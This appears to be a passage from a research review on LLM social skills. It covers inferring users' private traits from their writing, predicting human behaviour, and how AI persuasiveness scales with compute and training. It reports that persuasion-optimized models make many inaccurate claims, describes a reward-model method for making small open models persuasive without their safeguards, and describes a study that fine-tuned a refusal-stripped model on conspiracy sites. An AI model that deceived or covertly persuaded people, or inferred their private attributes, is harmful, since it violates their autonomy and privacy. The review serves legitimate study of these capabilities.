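Feng and colleagues also report that reasoning models "consistently underperform" on SOTOPIA, and suggest that social intelligence needs different abilities from analysis. This is the clearest case of a ranking that differs from general benchmarks. When models played both characters in the hard scenarios, o1 scored 5.69 and GPT-4o 6.97. But with GPT-4o as everyone's partner, o1 rose to 6.65 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.70, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't reason first. Much of the deficit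 therefore depends on the partner, possibly because two copies of a reasoning model bargain without reaching agreement.

*ZenGen* (2026) describes a longer process. Its developers find the questions a model gets wrong, have stronger models write new questions that test the same weakness, and train on worked answers before starting reinforcement learning. Some questions reward only the correct answer. Others use a checklist, with items such as whether the response takes account of what a character could see. The score is the weighted share of items that the response satisfies:

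score = Σ (weight × 1 if satisfied, 0 if not) / Σ weight

Across five written benchmarks, the average gain ranged from 4.3 points for a 27-billion-parameter model to 7.8 for one with 8 billion. The trained 27-billion-parameter model averaged 79.8%, compared with 78.4% for GPT-5.5, which still scored higher on two of the five benchmarks.

### Training compared with size

Two of these projects started training from Qwen3-8B and also tested Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, so we can compare the effect of training with the effect of size.

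| Project | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after social training | Qwen3-32B | Growth in size with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, eight tests | 58.8% | 72.7% | 66.2% | about 13 times |
| *ZenGen*, five tests | 64.9% | 72.6% | 70.3% | about 7 times |

The last column assumes that multiplying model size by a given factor always adds the same number of points. In the first row, a fourfold increase adds 7.5 points, so a tenfold increase would add about 12.4, and matching the 13.9 points from training would take a model about 13 times as large. These estimates are rough, but in both projects training raised scores more than quadrupling model size did.

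Gains from training apply to written tests similar to the training questions, and gains in interaction may come partly from non-social skills. Kim and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on social scenarios and robot tasks, and its success rate in their household tests rose from 26.8% to 52.9%. Its execution improved by about 22 points and its reasoning by only 9, so it had mostly learned to operate the robot.

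Small models may also be easier to improve because stronger ones can teach them. *ZenGen* used much larger models to write questions and worked answers, and Feng and colleagues began with conversations generated by GPT-4o. With such training, small models can gain a social skill soon after large ones do. Whether it can improve the best models much further is less certain, though training on human-written questions with definite answers doesn't require a stronger model.

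None of the three projects tested whether the training also improved mathematics or coding, so the gains may include some general improvement in reasoning. Mathematics and coding also improve with practice, so social skill is not unusual in this respect. But if training can improve social skill as much as a tenfold increase in size, then when models become socially skilled depends on what developers choose to train as well as on scale. Two models of the same size could differ widely in social skill, and a company that sells companion chatbots has more reason to train it than one that sells coding tools. Mathematics and coding may currently be ahead of social skill partly because of where developers have spent their effort.

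## Inferring who a user is and predicting what people will do

Test writers invent the characters in false-belief stories and simulated households, so they decide what each character thinks. With real people, researchers can check a model's guess against evidence such as survey answers. If predicting text teaches models about writers, as Andreas's experiment suggests, models should become good at such guesses early.

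### Traits in ordinary writing

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can work out personal facts that writers never meant to reveal. In one example, someone complains online about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

Researchers read 520 real Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments, and labeled whatever they could infer about eight attributes, including age, income and location. They kept the 1,066 labels they felt fairly certain about. Nine models then guessed the same attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and its first three guesses included it 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%), and worst on education (68%) and income (63%). It also worked about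 240 times faster than a person, at a hundredth of the cost.

Accuracy rose with model size. Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion, a gain of about 0.6 in log-odds. Staab and colleagues did not compare this gain with the same models' gains on general benchmarks, so it isn't clear which rose faster. Newer models also have little room to improve on this test, because its answer key consists of human judgments, and two labelers who both felt fairly certain about an attribute agreed only 90% of the time.

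Some of this skill is general knowledge. Anyone who knows that drivers make hook turns in Melbourne can place the commuter there without thinking about the commuter's mind. GPT-4 matched 84% of the labels for which people often needed a web search, but only 78% of a group of labels that required more reasoning and less searching. Larger models may do better partly because they have learned more facts.

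Removing obvious clues gave limited protection. After commercial software deleted every place name it detected, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%. GPT-4 could still use slang and other indirect clues.

Staab and colleagues kept the real profiles private, so later researchers built substitutes. One substitute, described in *SPARC* (2026), is a public set of more than 7,800 Reddit-like comments that language models wrote while playing fictional people. *SPARC* itself extends the task to transcribed speech.

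### Personality, mood and invented details

Personality is harder to infer than location. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 interviewed people and then estimated their personality traits. Its estimates correlated with scores on standard questionnaires at 0.44 at most, so they explained no more than a fifth of the variation in people's scores.

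A small average error can be misleading because most people score near the middle on most traits, so a model that guesses "average" for everyone will rarely be far off. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) compared models' estimates with this generic guess and found that many stayed close to it, even when the model had a sample of the person's writing. The clearest exceptions involved GPT-4, and only on some traits.

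Models also fabricate parts of user profiles, according to *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, for conclusions about users that went beyond the evidence. It reports that a model's own audit of its guesses is misleading. Someone who mentions a child's school is probably a parent but isn't necessarily married. A model that records both as facts will seem better at inferring who its users are than it is.

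A correct inference is useful only if it changes what the model does. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) measured 1,667 Reddit users in several contexts each. Changes within the same person from one context to another made up 74% of the variation in psychological profiles, and differences between people made up 26%, so someone's current state accounts for more of their profile than their usual character does. Yet the models gave similar responses whatever state the user was in. They may have failed to detect the state, or detected it without adjusting their responses.

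Software built around a model can help it use what it infers. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes recent systems that observe a user's activity, record inferences about it, and use them to predict the user's next actions and goals.

### Predicting how a group will answer

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers to surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other questions, from people in more than 130 countries. A model reads a description of a group and predicts what share of it chose each option. The score compares the model's error with that of a guess that divides people equally between the options:

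score = 100 × (1 − model's error / equal-split error)

Suppose 70% of a group would flip a switch that saves five people but kills two, and 30% would do nothing. Predicting an equal split would be off by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 60% and 40% is off by 10, half as much, so it scores 50. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does worse than an equal split scores below zero. The actual benchmark divides the model's error by the average equal-split error for the whole dataset.

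Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Models predicted people's stated opinions better than their choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. On questions about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, even the best models often did worse than guessing that answers would be split equally, perhaps because developers train them not to express such views.

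Scores rose with model size. Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of points, but the gains seem to slow down in their figures for the post-trained Qwen2.5 models. Going from 3 to 32 billion parameters raised the score from −12.0 to 23.8. At that rate, going from 32 to 72 billion should have added about 12 points, but it added 4. Some of the early gain may have come from learning to write out sensible percentages, as the test requires, rather than from understanding people better.

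Extra reasoning made almost no difference. o4-mini's score rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it reasoned first. Reasoning did greatly improve models' scores on FANToM's belief questions, but those questions have logical answers. People often answer surveys by habit or feeling, so a model that thinks the question through may predict a more rational answer than people give.

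*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found something similar. The small GPT-4.1 Nano simulated people's attitudes to computer security better than the full GPT-4.1, and extended reasoning did not help GPT-5.

Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people's answers became more divided, and on the most divisive questions post-trained models did worse than the original models. Post-training teaches a model to find one good answer, which helps if nearly everyone gives that answer but not if the group is split.

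Hu and colleagues also compared eight models' SimBench scores with their scores on general benchmarks. The correlation was 0.94 for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 0.86 for graduate-level science, and only 0.48 for competition mathematics. With only eight models, the correlation could plausibly be from 0.70 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from −0.34 to 0.89 for competition mathematics, so the difference between the two is suggestive at best.

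### Centaur and its critics

Researchers can also train a model specifically to predict people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. Training took five days on a single processor.

Centaur predicted each choice made by people who were not in its training data, using their earlier choices in the same experiment. The measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what the person did. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and psychologists' specialized models 0.56. Because *e*^−0.44 ≈ 0.64, Centaur typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialized models. Centaur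 beat the specialized models in every experiment but one.

Centaur also predicted people's behavior well in variations of experiments it was trained on, such as a treasure-hunting game in which magic carpets replaced the original spaceships. It predicted behavior better than Llama even in logical reasoning tasks, which the researchers had deliberately left out of its training.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned how Centaur predicts people's choices. They replaced the instructions for four experiments with an order to always choose the letter J. A model that understood this order would have chosen J every time, and so predicted people badly. In all four experiments, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models did. In two of them, it did so even when given only the list of past choices. People's choices contain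 patterns, such as a tendency to repeat the last one, and Centaur can use these without knowing what the task is. But it did better with the real instructions, so it doesn't ignore them entirely.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior but not cognition, since it proposes no mechanism. Critics in a Science news article (2025) pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and react faster than any person.

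Five days of specialized training made Centaur excellent at predicting laboratory choices, but that skill carries over only partly to new kinds of question. It scored 8.5 on SimBench, a mediocre result for predicting how people answer questions in general. The Llama model it came from scored lower, but reached 16.6 after ordinary post-training.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

A model might also predict how people's answers change when they read or see something. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They asked GPT-4 to answer as various Americans would, with and without the experimental material. If its simulated people rate a policy 52 out of 100 in the control group and 55 after reading an argument for it, the predicted effect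 is 3 points.

Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, doing at least as well as human forecasters. The study has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology. According to the abstract of that version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, many of the experiments were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have remembered those results.

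Predicting the results of experiments outside surveys is a harder test. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had a model predict the outcomes of 276 experiments on real-world behavior from the economics literature. The model was right 78% of the time, but did worse on topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

These results bear on whether developers could train a persuader on simulated people instead of real ones. A correlation of 0.85 is encouraging, but the 476 effects came from very different experiments. Training would require choosing between two similar arguments, which is harder than telling a strong treatment from a useless one. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size, so a model that doubled every effect would score just as well.

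GPT-4 is also a 2023 model, and a result for one model can't show a trend with scale.

### Groups and individuals

Predicting a group is different from predicting a person. Suppose 70% of a town supports a new bridge. A model that predicts 70% is right about the town. If it guesses that every resident supports the bridge, it will be right about 70% of them, even though it can't tell residents apart. Another model might rank the residents perfectly from most to least supportive but overestimate everyone's support, and so be wrong about the town. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that both mismatches can occur in practice.

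*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) tested both skills on the same people. It used "digital twins", which are models told to answer as a particular person would. Each twin was given its person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to misinformation.

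On average, the twins' mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations. A random sample of about eight people would estimate the human mean with similar accuracy. The table shows how well the twins predicted individuals. An accuracy of 1 means a perfect match, and the correlation measures how well the model distinguishes between people.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
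|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 background facts, such as age and party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

With no information about the person, the model predicted answers with an accuracy of 0.734, because it could draw on how people in general tend to answer. Adding hundreds of the person's own answers raised accuracy by only 0.014. Those answers helped more with distinguishing people from one another, but a correlation of 0.20 still explains only about 4% of the differences between them. The twins also varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

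Earlier studies reported that twins performed much better. Peng and colleagues point out that one of these studies calculated correlations across questions for each person, instead of across people for each question. A model can do well on that measure just by predicting the popular answer to each question.

Peng and colleagues repeated the test with several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the older GPT-4.1 performed best overall. General benchmark scores rose quickly over roughly the same period, so on this evidence, the trend for predicting individuals is much flatter than the trend for general performance.

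Part of the problem may be that the experiments Centaur was trained on don't follow the same person from one task to another. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) therefore had 591 people complete several tasks each for *Cross-Centaur*, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behavior in another. When the model predicted choices in social tasks, such as dividing money, from behavior in other kinds of tasks, it typically gave the actual choice a probability of 31%, compared with 30% for Centaur. The gains were small throughout, but they depended on giving the model the right person's record, so it had learned something about individuals.

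Model size made little difference in the same tests. Without special training, Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-8B in six of eight comparisons across tasks, and the difference was always less than one percentage point. Asking either model to reason first made its predictions worse in all eight.

### Growth with computation

Most of these comparisons mix size with other differences between models. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of computation using 85 small models that had the same design and training text but varied a hundredfold in computation. The models predicted how groups in 17 countries and regions answered the World Values Survey, what people chose in Centaur's psychology experiments, and how Americans in a long-running study answered in 2019, given their answers since 1986.

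Predictions improved steadily on all three as computation increased. The trend explained 85% of the variation between models for opinions, 88% for the long-running study and 97% for the experiments. This is strong evidence that models learn to predict people from text alone, without feedback from users.

The rates differed greatly, though. Ziems and colleagues used 35 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to estimate how much more computation a given accuracy would take. For one game in which people learn by trial and error which option pays best, raising accuracy from 72% to 90% would take about 40 times as much computation. For the long-running study, going from 65% to 70% would take more than 1,000 times as much, and accuracy might never pass 77%. In log-odds, accuracy would rise by about 0.8 per tenfold increase in computation for the game and by less than 0.1 for the study.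 The study task is to predict what will happen to a particular person over many years, so this is further evidence that models improve slowly at predicting individuals.

These forecasts extrapolate far beyond the models tested, and some may be optimistic. Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times the computation could reduce the error for opinions in Myanmar from 0.48 to about zero. Their estimate assumes that each tenfold increase in computation removes the same amount of error. If each increase instead removes the same proportion, as in the scaling law they start from, the error would fall only to about 0.16.

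They also compared the 35 models' predictions with a general factor drawn from tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. This factor explained 60% of the variation in how well models predicted opinions in Canada, but only 6% for Pakistan. Predictions tended to follow general ability more closely for places that the training text mentions more often. In at least a third of the psychology experiments, including some in which people differ widely in patience or attitude to risk, the researchers don't expect scale alone to improve accuracy. After they trained small models directly on the data, size affected accuracy in only one of the five hardest cases.

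Ziems and colleagues did not measure growth in prediction and general ability on a common scale. But where more computation improves prediction little or not at all, prediction must be improving more slowly than performance on general benchmarks, which rises with scale. For well-documented groups, prediction seems to improve along with general ability, and none of these studies shows it improving faster.

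Among the 35 models, skill at predicting people was more closely related to knowledge and knowledge-based reasoning than to programming and multi-step reasoning. SimBench scores also correlate only weakly with scores on competition mathematics. Training on mathematics and code may therefore do little to improve how well models predict people.

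## How much persuasion grows with model scale

A model that predicts people well may still fail to change their minds. Researchers test whether it can by asking people for their views before and after they receive its messages.

### How a persuasion experiment works

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three such experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant first rated their agreement with a position on one issue from 0 to 100 and wrote down their reasons. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for the position or to join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave the conversation after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and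 nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same position again.

Suppose the average answer rose from 45 to 56 among people who talked to the chatbot, and from 45 to 48 in the control group. The persuasive effect is 56 − 48 = 8 points, not 11, because some people change their answer even if nobody argues with them. Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, the chatbot should be the only systematic difference between them.

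The initial rating also makes the estimate more precise, because people who agreed strongly at the start usually still agree at the end. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the first explains 0.8² = 64% of the variation in the second. Detecting a 2-point difference between two ways of arguing then takes about 880 people per version, compared with about 2,450 in the earlier example.

A rating given straight after a conversation may be partly politeness. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again a month after they had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months.

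Studies don't always measure persuasion in the same unit. Hackenburg and colleagues report average movement along the 100-point scale, while Chen and colleagues' main figures are changes in the share of people who support a policy. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 becomes a supporter, while someone who moves from 10 to 40 is still an opponent despite moving three times as far. When Chen and colleagues' chatbots raised support for in-state tuition by 20 percentage points, the average answer moved only 14% of the way along the scale.

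### Single messages in 2024

Early studies of scale tested written messages, not conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages of roughly 200 words on ten American policy questions. They then compared the opinions of people who had read one with those of a control group, using 25,982 participants in all. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points, and the effect grew with the logarithm of the number of parameters:

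gain in points = 1.26 × ln(growth in parameters)

A tenfold increase in parameters therefore adds 1.26 × 2.30 ≈ 2.9 points, whether the model grows from 1 billion to 10 billion or from 100 billion to 1 trillion. On a graph with a linear parameter axis, the curve climbs steeply at first and is almost flat for the largest models.

To find out why larger models were more persuasive, the researchers then scored the messages for length, readability, and moral and emotional language. They also scored task completion, meaning how well each model wrote coherently, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. Only task completion reliably predicted persuasion, and once the researchers controlled for it, model size no longer made a significant difference. Larger models seem to have been more persuasive mainly because small models often failed to produce a usable argument. The largest models already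 had perfect task completion scores, so the researchers expected little further gain from scale.

Direct comparisons between models fit this explanation. The formula predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters, the size the researchers assumed for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, should beat one with 7 billion by 4.7 points. In fact, neither model was significantly more persuasive than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5. But a 200-word message gives a capable model little chance to use its abilities, because it can't answer objections or add evidence when the reader has doubts.

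### Conversations and ten times the computation

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 shifted them 52% more. If stronger models also make better use of conversation, their persuasiveness in conversation might keep growing with scale after their messages stop getting more persuasive.

The researchers measured scale as the computation used in training. Across the 17 models in this part of the analysis, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Because differences in post-training could distort that figure, they also trained open models with half a billion to 405 billion parameters for conversation, using the same 100,000 examples for each. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 points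 (1.42 to 2.25), which is the best available estimate of the effect of scale alone on persuasion. The largest of these models used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest, which implies a gain of 6.8 points at that rate.

Models that companies had post-trained in their own ways showed no reliable trend. The estimate was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in scale, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval includes the slope for all models, so scale may still help at the frontier, and other differences between the companies' models may be hiding the effect. The computation figures below are outside estimates.

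| Model | Training computation compared with GPT-4o | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 points |
| GPT-4.5 | about 5.5 times | 10.5 points |
| Grok 3 (early version) | about 12 times | 9.1 points |

At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, GPT-4.5 should have beaten both versions of GPT-4o by about 1.2 points. It beat the older version by 1.9 and lost to the newer one by 1.3. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size and differ in their post-training. In a direct comparison, the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, a gain that would otherwise take about 160 times as much computation:

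10^(3.5 / 1.59) ≈ 160

Persuasion can therefore rise quickly from one release to the next even though it rises slowly with scale. GPT-4o's persuasive effect grew by more than a third in about seven months, with no sign that OpenAI was trying to make it more persuasive. A safety tester who tracked only model size would have missed this increase.

### From a 10-point effect to a 20-point effect

GPT-4.5 moves opinion by about 10 points. At a slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, moving opinion by 20 points would take roughly 10 / 1.59 ≈ 6.3 more tenfold increases, or about 2 million times as much computation. A small change in the slope would change this estimate enormously.

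| Slope | Points per tenfold increase | Computation needed for 10 more points |
|---|---|---|
| All models, low end of the interval | 1.07 | 2 billion times |
| All models, best estimate | 1.59 | 2 million times |
| Same post-training, best estimate | 1.83 | 290,000 times |
| All models, high end of the interval | 2.13 | 50,000 times |

With the slope for companies' own models, 0.32, the answer would be more than 31 tenfold increases, which is meaningless as a forecast.

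The calculation also extends the line too far. The largest model in the experiments used about 64,000 times as much computation as the smallest, so a forecast for 2 million times the frontier's computation extends further than the whole range of the data. A straight line fitted that range about as well as a more flexible curve did, but that doesn't rule out a bend at larger scales. Hackenburg and colleagues extrapolate only to 10 and 100 times the computation of the largest models, where they predict gains of 1.59 and 3.19 points.

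The line could bend downward if each gain leaves fewer people open to persuasion. For example, a participant who starts at 90 on the scale can move at most 10 points toward the chatbot's position.

Progress could also be faster than the line suggests. For the open models, the measure of computation depends only on the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so it doesn't account for better text or training methods, which can improve a model without making it larger. Nine-minute conversations with strangers also don't test the slower influence of the companions and assistants that Barnes described.

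Effects outside surveys may be much smaller. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot slipped arguments for a universal basic income into people's conversations. A single open conversation on the subject moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and the hidden arguments had about a tenth of that effect. This may be because participants rarely reached a point where the argument fitted. A more capable model might find more openings, but it can't persuade people about a subject they don't discuss.

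### Personalization

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added an average of 0.43 points to persuasion (0.22 to 0.64). They gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons, and in later experiments added age, education, party, political knowledge and other details. They tried putting the information in the model's instructions, training models on conversations that included it, and using it to choose between possible replies. No method added more than 1 point. If skill at modeling minds drove persuasion, information about the listener should have helped much more.

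Mind-modeling may still be useful for persuasion despite this result. Models without a profile could still learn about participants from what they typed, so the experiment measures only what a profile adds to a conversation. Models may also be bad at using profiles, as Peng and colleagues' digital twins were.

The results for different argument strategies point the same way, though. The researchers randomly assigned models one of eight sets of instructions. Two depend heavily on the listener's point of view. "Deep canvassing" means drawing out someone's views before arguing, and "moral reframing" means tying the case to that person's values. Both were less persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The best instructions told the model to supply facts and evidence, which raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

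### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations to see why facts helped. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all versions of the experiment, and 75% when only companies' own models were included. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions.

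The claims may not be the only cause, because instructions to use facts can also change a model's tone and confidence. But if they are the main cause, they help explain why persuasion depends so little on scale, since a small model can also produce many claims, especially if they don't all have to be true.

Many of them weren't. A search-enabled model checked 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It judged 81% of the claims to be more accurate than not. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were more accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

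| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |

Instructions to use facts had the same drawback. They cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o.

False claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims more likely appear because a model trying to produce as many claims as possible runs out of good ones. Either way, few listeners could check 25 claims in nine minutes.

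The researchers also estimated that combining the most effective model, instructions and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version of the experiment. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the estimate was 26.5 points. With this combination, the models made 22 claims per conversation on average, 30% of them inaccurate. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, going from 9.4 to 15.9 points through scale alone would take more than 10,000 times as much computation. Someone who wants a more persuasive model today can therefore gain much more from changing its instructions and training than from waiting for a larger one.

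### Do general gains drive persuasion?

Chen and colleagues tested newer models and reached a different conclusion. They ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans and seven models, in August and November 2025, and argue that recent progress in general capabilities has made models substantially more persuasive. In an earlier experiment using Claude 3.5, some of the same researchers had found no significant difference between a chatbot and a campaign advertisement. The 2025 models were clearly more persuasive than the advertisements on both the minimum wage and college tuition.

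Models therefore seem to have become more persuasive, but that doesn't show that general capability was responsible. Companies also changed their models' post-training during this period, and GPT-4o shows how much that can matter. If general capability were the main cause, the most generally capable models should also be the most persuasive.

Grok 4 does not fit this prediction well. Chen and colleagues cite xAI's report that it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3. Yet it came last in all six comparisons on the five-point opinion scale, behind models such as GPT-4.1 and Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the share of people persuaded, it beat GPT-4.1 in one comparison, on the minimum wage. In the first experiment, Grok 4 typically wrote 648 words per conversation, almost exactly as many as Claude Sonnet 4, which ranked first, so writing less does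 not explain its low rank there.

One exception can't rule out a strong relationship, just as two pairs of models couldn't show that SocialArena scores are unrelated to problem-solving. Another test is to compare successive models from the same developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had an older model in the first experiment and a newer one in the second. The raw effects aren't comparable, because the first experiment included people who already agreed with the chatbot, while the second assigned the chatbot to argue against each person's view. But Grok 4 was in both, so the table divides each model's effect on the five-point scale by Grok 4's effect in the same experiment. It covers the two positions that chatbots defended both times.

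| Models | For in-state tuition: older | For in-state tuition: newer | Against a higher minimum wage: older | Against a higher minimum wage: newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | 1.24 | 1.69 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 1.09 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.10 |

Claude's gain on tuition is the only one of the six changes that clearly exceeds the margin of error. The newer models gained an average of about 11% relative to Grok 4, but the margin of error is larger than that gain. The most informative case is Gemini 3, which did no better on the minimum wage than the lightweight model it replaced in the comparison, even though analysts described its release as the largest jump in general performance in more than half a year.

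So newer models are probably somewhat more persuasive, but these experiments show no improvement as large as the one in mathematics and coding. They also can't rule out a moderate gain in each generation, which would add up over several years.

The ranking of models also depends on their instructions. In the second experiment, GPT-5 raised the share of people who took its side by 20.4 percentage points when Chen and colleagues simply told it to persuade, and by 11.0 when they told it to use information. It ranked first of the four models with the first instructions and last with the second. The 9.4-point difference is larger than the 6.9-point gap between the best and worst models overall. Testing GPT-5 with only the second instructions would therefore have underestimated how persuasive it can be.

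Chen and colleagues borrowed the instructions to use information from the British experiments but found no overall advantage, which also conflicts with the finding that facts persuade best. The instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT-5 less persuasive. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. On the five-point scale, the instructions had a slightly larger average effect on both issues in both experiments, though the differences were small enough to be chance. Facts may shift people's answers along the scale without moving many more people past the midpoint.

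Chen and colleagues rated the content of the conversations and found that citing sources and numbers was not clearly linked to persuasion. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest link. But a chatbot may suggest a petition because someone already seems convinced, so this is weak evidence that such appeals work.

### Training models to persuade

Developers could also train models directly to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways with open models. The simpler was to train a model to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, which added only 0.26 points, a gain that could be due to chance. The other used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the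 reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect.

Choosing replies this way added 2.32 points on average. Getting the same gain from scale would take about 19 times as much computation, at the rate for models with identical post-training. The method raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore have a model as persuasive as what was recently a leading commercial model, but without its safeguards. The reward model added only 0.63 points on average to companies' own models. The researchers suggest that these models' possible replies are too similar to leave much choice.

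Such training could probably increase persuasion further. The reward model chose between replies written under the same instructions, so it could not switch to a better general approach. It also learned from much less data than a company could afford. At the price Barnes assumed for paid chats, 56,283 conversations would cost about $190,000, a tiny fraction of the budget Barnes imagined.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026) seems to contradict these results, since imitation worked and learning from preferences didn't. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been modified to remove most of its tendency to refuse requests. They trained it on conspiracy websites to overcome its remaining refusals, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one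 had persuaded people better than the other. They then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. The texts were either neutral or written by GPT-4 or one of the three trained versions. Every model's texts drew on a profile of the reader.

| Source of the text | Average change in opinion | Change beyond neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 | – |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 | 0.046 |
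| The same model after training on persuasive arguments | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| The same model after training on pairs as well | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 | −0.002 |

Training on persuasive arguments more than doubled the change beyond that produced by neutral text. The two versions differed by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest effect. Adding the pairs made no significant difference.

The models' different starting points may explain the apparent contradiction. Hackenburg and colleagues' models could already hold an ordinary conversation, so they had little left to learn from imitation. A model that has just learned to write like a conspiracy website may first need to learn how to set out an argument, like the small models in the 2024 study. The pairs also came from the same collection of arguments as the previous stage of training, so they may have contained little new material. Dalmiere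 and colleagues did not test persuasive training without the conspiracy stage or preregister their analysis.

In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 Turbo was among the most persuasive models, but here GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, even when it had a profile of each reader. The difference may come from how the researchers produced or presented the texts, so the result doesn't show that a small trained model is generally more persuasive than GPT-4.

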